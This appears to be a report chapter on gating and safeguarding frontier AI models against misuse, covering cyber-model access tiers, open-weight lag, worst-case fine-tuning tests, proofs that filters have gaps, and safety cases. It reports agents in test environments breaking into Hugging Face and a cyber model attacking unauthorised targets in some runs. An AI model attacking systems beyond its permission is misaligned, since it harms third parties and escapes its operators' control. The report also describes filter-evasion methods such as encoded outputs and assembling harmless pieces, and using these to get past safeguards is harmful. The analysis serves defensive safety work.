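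Astra also has a monitor for unauthorised actions by the model itself. It checks the model's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and it can stop a task. OpenAI says this takes significant computing power. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the programming interface ends. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. For a company that runs an agent overnight, such a false alarm is more disruptive than a fallback to a weaker model would be.

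#### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that only a few approved customers could use it at first, because of fears that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks. Riley (2026) adds in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that these customers came from Daybreak Red and that, by default, their software had to connect from approved networks. A stolen password would therefore not be enough to use the model from elsewhere. OpenAI planned to extend access to the rest of Daybreak Red within weeks.

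Approving the customer doesn't guarantee that the model will attack only what the customer has permission to test. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on an assigned task. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within authorised targets and tested it on difficult tasks surrounded by other systems that were easy to break into. Without safety instructions, the model attacked those systems in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When the model was given safety instructions, OpenAI observed no violations. The test resembles an incident that OpenAI already knew about, so it is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in unfamiliar situations.

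Irregular, an outside security company, found the restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, broadly comparable to Astra, the model behind the public product, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. OpenAI reported a larger advantage for GPT-6 Cyber. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's tests. If Irregular is right, the permissions matter more than the special training, as they did with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

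Early use has helped defenders. A research campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that its developer, Mozilla, rated as high severity, and Mozilla has since repaired many of them. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said the earlier GPT-5.6-Cyber made fewer needless refusals, which helps authorised researchers keep their momentum. His comment is a customer's endorsement, since SpecterOps had early access and OpenAI published the comment, but it is consistent with the wider complaints about refusals that Axios reported.

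#### Who gets the head start

Other developers have adopted similar schemes. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first in September, and in October Anthropic reorganised its verification programme into three tiers. Each scheme gives approved users time to find and fix flaws before equally capable models become widely available.

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts this as a practical response but objects to how it distributes the benefit. Large companies can handle the paperwork and contracts that access requires. Much of their software depends on open-source projects, whose maintainers often have no security budget. Those maintainers may receive many reports from other people's AI tools without having the tools themselves, and they remain exposed when attackers get similar models. O'Shei would rather see more effort go into hardening the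 software than into checking customers' identities.

OpenAI has answered part of this objection. It is extending early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual security researchers, and it has created a separate group in Daybreak Red for defenders of critical infrastructure. It has also worked with open-source developers to report and repair flaws that its models found, including more than 400 in the kernel, or core, of one popular operating system. But maintainers still have to check and apply the repairs, so a head start helps such a project only if it also gets the people or tools to use it.

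## Where gates fail and how to choose safeguards

Gates give defenders a head start only until anyone can download an equally capable model. Gates run on the developer's servers, so a copy of the weights doesn't include them. Gates can also fail on a model that the developer still controls, and there are mathematical limits on how reliable a filter can be.

### Weights outside the developer's control

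*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give similar or longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its index since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

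A gate on a new closed model therefore probably delays wide access to its abilities by three to seven months. The delay could be longer for a model reserved for vetted customers, since Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. It could also be longer for subjects that open-weight developers filter out of their training data, and a general index wouldn't show that difference.

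Theft of the weights would end the delay at once, so a developer who relies on gates also has to protect the weights. The damage would depend partly on how the developer had built the model. If the developer had confined knowledge of a dangerous subject to a removable module, a stolen copy would include that knowledge only if it was the full version rather than the public one.

Some dangerous capability can also get past gates that work as intended. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmless answers from a safeguarded model could close about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model. A classifier that judges each answer separately would let these answers through, so developers also have to look for accounts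 that collect large numbers of answers, though a big customer's ordinary use may look similar.

### Testing the worst case before release

In 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of language models. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of what someone could do with the model after modifying it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could.

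They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training systems, they first produced a version that almost never refused and kept its general abilities. They then trained versions to do as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. But on four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. The finding that gpt-oss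 stayed below o3 therefore depends partly on the choice of tests.

The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The modified model did slightly better on professional-level hacking challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve three-quarters of them. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints.

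Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too soon on a promising approach. More specialised training couldn't easily fix these, which made the release look safer at the time, but general progress could fix them in later models. In October 2026, 14 months after the study, GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it did this for six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

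OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets in the pretraining data by about half. This seems to have had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability and no such cut. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in other ways, but it fits the earlier evidence that a filter has to catch nearly all the relevant text.

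OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because it added little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other models any extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. But they warn against considering only the added risk of each release, because a series of small increases can still reach a dangerous level.

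### Limits on any filter

A perfect filter may be impossible even for a model that never leaves its developer's servers. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that judge text by its meaning, for example by deciding whether a program is malicious. Rice's theorem implies that no method can decide this correctly for every program.

The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, so strictly it doesn't cover real ones, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't rule out a filter that judges most programs correctly and blocks the doubtful ones. Such a filter would block some harmless programs, much as Anthropic's safety margin does.

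Filters can also miss disguised answers. Suppose a model can put its answer into any reversible code that a user specifies, and the filter sees only the coded answer. Any harmless-looking text could then be a harmful answer in code. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if such a filter must block every output the user might be able to decode into something harmful, it has to block either all outputs or none. Anthropic's newer classifiers, however, also see the request and read the model's activations. The proof doesn't apply to filters that see the request, and Glukhov and colleagues didn't consider filters that read activations.

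#### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

A user can also assemble something harmful from answers that a filter is right to allow. Glukhov and colleagues write this as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where w is the harmful result, each e is a harmless piece, and S is the plan for combining them. Malicious software, for example, can consist of functions that all have ordinary uses. A filter that examines one conversation at a time can't detect the whole if the pieces come from separate conversations.

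This helps only a user who knows the plan but lacks some of the pieces. A user could get any text past a useful filter by asking for one letter at a time, but would need to have the text already. The problem is therefore more serious with an experienced programmer who wants to save time than with a novice who doesn't know what a biological weapon requires. It gets worse if the model supplies the plan or if other software combines the pieces automatically.

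Glukhov and colleagues show that, in the most extreme case, a system with only two permitted answers could still reveal any text, one bit at a time. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 requests. Each answer would pass a filter, but anyone monitoring the account would probably notice the pattern. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and use access controls and monitoring as well as better classifiers.

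#### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter usually has much less computing power than the model it protects, because a larger one would add too much cost and delay. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can leave a gap. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. In one version, solving the puzzle means squaring a number r repeatedly, t times in all, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n:

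r → r² → r⁴ → … → r^(2ᵗ) (mod n)

Each step of the puzzle needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't speed up solving it. The puzzle's maker knows the two prime factors of n and can use them as a shortcut. If the puzzle has too many steps for the filter but not for the model, only the model can read the message.

Ball and colleagues use this to show that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is a model that responds to harmful requests which no much faster filter can tell apart from the innocent ones. This result depends on several assumptions:

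- Time-lock puzzles exist. Nobody has proved this, and the version above would fail if someone found a fast way to factor n. AI findings recently led the US National Security Agency to urge an immediate move to newer encryption, according to Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.
- The filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its weights.
- The model opens the puzzle and obeys the message inside. Ball and colleagues construct a model that does this, and they accept that its behaviour may seem contrived.

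*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the published version, defends the last assumption. An outside body that imposes a filter without seeing a model's weights needs one that works for every model, so a single model on which the filter fails is enough to defeat it. The paper suggests that government auditors should therefore have access to the weights.

They also prove a result about filters that check a model's answers, which holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. The result concerns a malicious model and a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can readily recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The result is less relevant to weapons, where a specialist can usually recognise a dangerous answer.

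Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says the research shows that jailbreaks will always exist if developers devote less computing power to safety than to capability. That claim is broader than the theorem about requests, which shows only that some models have this weakness. The theorem also doesn't cover probes, because they read the model's own activations. If the model has to decode a hidden request before answering it, a probe might detect the request at that point.

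The proofs are good reasons not to promise that a filter will stop every attack. They don't show how much work it takes to get past a particular gate, or whether the developer would notice an attack before it succeeded. Finding that out requires the kind of testing that outside teams have done on recent models.

### Two ways to argue that a deployment is safe

No gate is perfect, so developers need another way to show that a deployment is safe enough. Some industries use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some AI developers and outside researchers have begun exploring similar documents for AI safeguards. A developer can argue either that the model cannot give dangerous help or that its safeguards will keep people from getting it.

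A simple calculation shows how the two arguments differ:

expected extra attacks per year = N × p × u

Here N is the number of serious attempts to misuse the model each year, p is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, and u is the chance that the model's help then turns a failed attack into a successful one. Suppose N is 100, p is 2% and u is 5%. Multiplying them gives 0.1 extra successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. If someone stole the weights, p would rise to 100% and the result to five a year. These figures are invented, and the real ones are very uncertain.

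#### Inability

A developer making an inability argument tries to show that u is close to zero. If the model can't give useful help, it doesn't matter much whether the gates hold. The developer has to define how much help would be dangerous, test the model on tasks that resemble the real work, and show that even at its best it falls well short of that level.

Tampering tests are essential here because a low score may mean only that the developer has suppressed the ability, as with RMU. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model. Che and colleagues recommend such tests for closed models too.

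The tests should also give the model relevant documents and tools. In the gpt-oss study, web search accounted for part of the improvement in biology.

The gpt-oss study is a good example of an inability argument because it defined the attacker's resources, compared the results with a known danger level and used much stronger training than most attackers could afford. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model. Their training dataset was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't add back the biology text that OpenAI had removed. A developer therefore needs a margin between the model's highest test result and the level it considers dangerous.

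For an open-weight model, that margin also has to last, because the developer can't withdraw the weights after release and people can combine them with better tools and training methods years later. The developer of a closed model can repeat the tests and add a gate if the results change.

#### Effective safeguards

If the model does have the dangerous ability, the developer has to show that p is small. This takes different evidence, including how long skilled testers need to find a jailbreak, how much useful help they get from it, and how quickly the developer notices and fixes it. The developer also has to show that its identity checks work and that its weights are secure. The Frontier Model Forum describes attempts to estimate the remaining risk by considering the individual controls, how well they work together, and the security of the surrounding infrastructure.

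Fine-tuning the model privately adds little to this argument, because the developer already accepts that the model has the dangerous capability. Fine-tuning matters more if customers can do it through an interface, since their training might weaken the model's refusals. Testers should then check whether the outer classifiers still work on the modified model.

A newly published jailbreak can make this kind of argument outdated overnight, but the developer can often repair the gate just as quickly. The argument doesn't work for downloadable weights, because the developer can't make users keep the safeguards.

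### Matching safeguards to the danger

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend controlling the training data for open-weight models, and using controls around the model for dangers that arise when it combines harmless knowledge. The table also covers imitation from the prompt and draws on the experiments in earlier sections.

| Source of the danger | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts, such as details of a pathogen | Filter the pretraining data or use a removable module; add classifiers for what remains | Filter before release, then test with fine-tuning and supplied documents |
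| Composed skills, such as writing exploits | Access tiers, classifiers and account monitoring | Release only if worst-case tests support an inability argument |
| Imitation from the prompt, such as voice copying | Check the output and require the speaker's consent | No reliable general safeguard; consider withholding the feature |

Real dangers often belong in more than one row. Filtering might remove many of the facts needed for a biological weapon without affecting a model's general skill at planning experiments, so a closed model may still need classifiers for biology.

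Filtering is the most demanding choice in the table because the developer must commit to it before pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that experiments with pretraining data can be expensive and error-prone, and that their results come slowly. It suggests that better methods for tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples could help developers choose what to filter out.

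Composed skills in open-weight models are the hardest case, because the developer can't remove them cleanly or control their use after release. If worst-case tests show a dangerous level of skill, the developer can only withhold the weights, release a weaker model, or delay release until defenders have had time to prepare.

### Hard limits, layers and the case against gates

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment (making a model follow human intentions and values). An aligned model has to consider context, because a question that is fine in a classroom may be unacceptable elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control would set limits that hold in every context, such as never giving detailed instructions for making a human pathogen more lethal.

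Treating capability control and alignment as separate goals would also encourage developers to look beyond post-training. If they think of dangerous abilities as an alignment problem, they may rely mainly on teaching the model to refuse, although they could also change the pretraining data or add outside controls. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that capability control causes most of the lost performance that people blame on alignment, and they point to needless refusals as a sign of this.

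Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers need separate limits in case alignment fails, in response to the objection that a perfectly aligned model would never help with a weapon. Their argument is convincing for a small number of extreme requests that almost nobody needs answered. It is less convincing for cybersecurity, where the right limit depends on who is asking and what they have permission to test. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, let approved defenders use their models to write exploits but block others from doing so.

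Another objection is that dangerous knowledge is too closely connected to useful knowledge to remove cleanly. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that removal will be imperfect, but argue that making an ability more expensive to recover still stops most attackers, because they have limited resources. This is reasonable if the cost is high enough to stop them, but some of the safeguards tested so far cost less than $100 to undo.

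#### Several imperfect layers

The usual response to imperfect safeguards is defence in depth, which means using several so that one can stop what another misses. GovAI sorts the five practices listed earlier into three levels: changes to the model, controls on its deployment, and governance, which covers the pre-release evaluations.

The benefit of extra layers depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If the same disguises work against all three, 10% still get through. Developers therefore gain more by combining different kinds of safeguard, as O'Brien and colleagues did with filtering and circuit breaking, than by adding another similar classifier.

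Layers also have to withstand repeated attempts. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) stated that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. Account monitoring helps because it can stop an attacker before the tenth attempt.

#### Who decides what people may use

Critics of gates point to the burden on legitimate users, such as needless refusals, interrupted tasks and identity checks. Developers publish refusal rates, but these don't measure how much useful work people lose or how many never apply for access.

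Gates also give a few companies, and the governments that can put pressure on them, the power to decide who may use an important technology. Mozilla argues for open models by citing groups that commercial developers would be unlikely to serve. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava diseases with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. These groups own their tools, so no company can withdraw access or change the terms.

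*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the same methods can also serve political censorship, and compares how easily someone could misuse controls at different stages. Changing the pretraining data takes enormous resources and access to the whole training process, while controls on a running model take little expertise and sometimes almost no computing power. A company can therefore repair a faulty gate or ban a political subject equally quickly.

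These objections are strongest when a gate blocks something that people can already do with an open-weight model. The gate then burdens honest users and barely slows an attacker, who can switch models. The objections are weaker when the closed model offers dangerous help that nobody can get elsewhere, especially if defenders use the delay to repair software or prepare in other ways. Because open-weight models are only three to seven months behind, developers should review their gates often and relax those that block only what open-weight models can already do.
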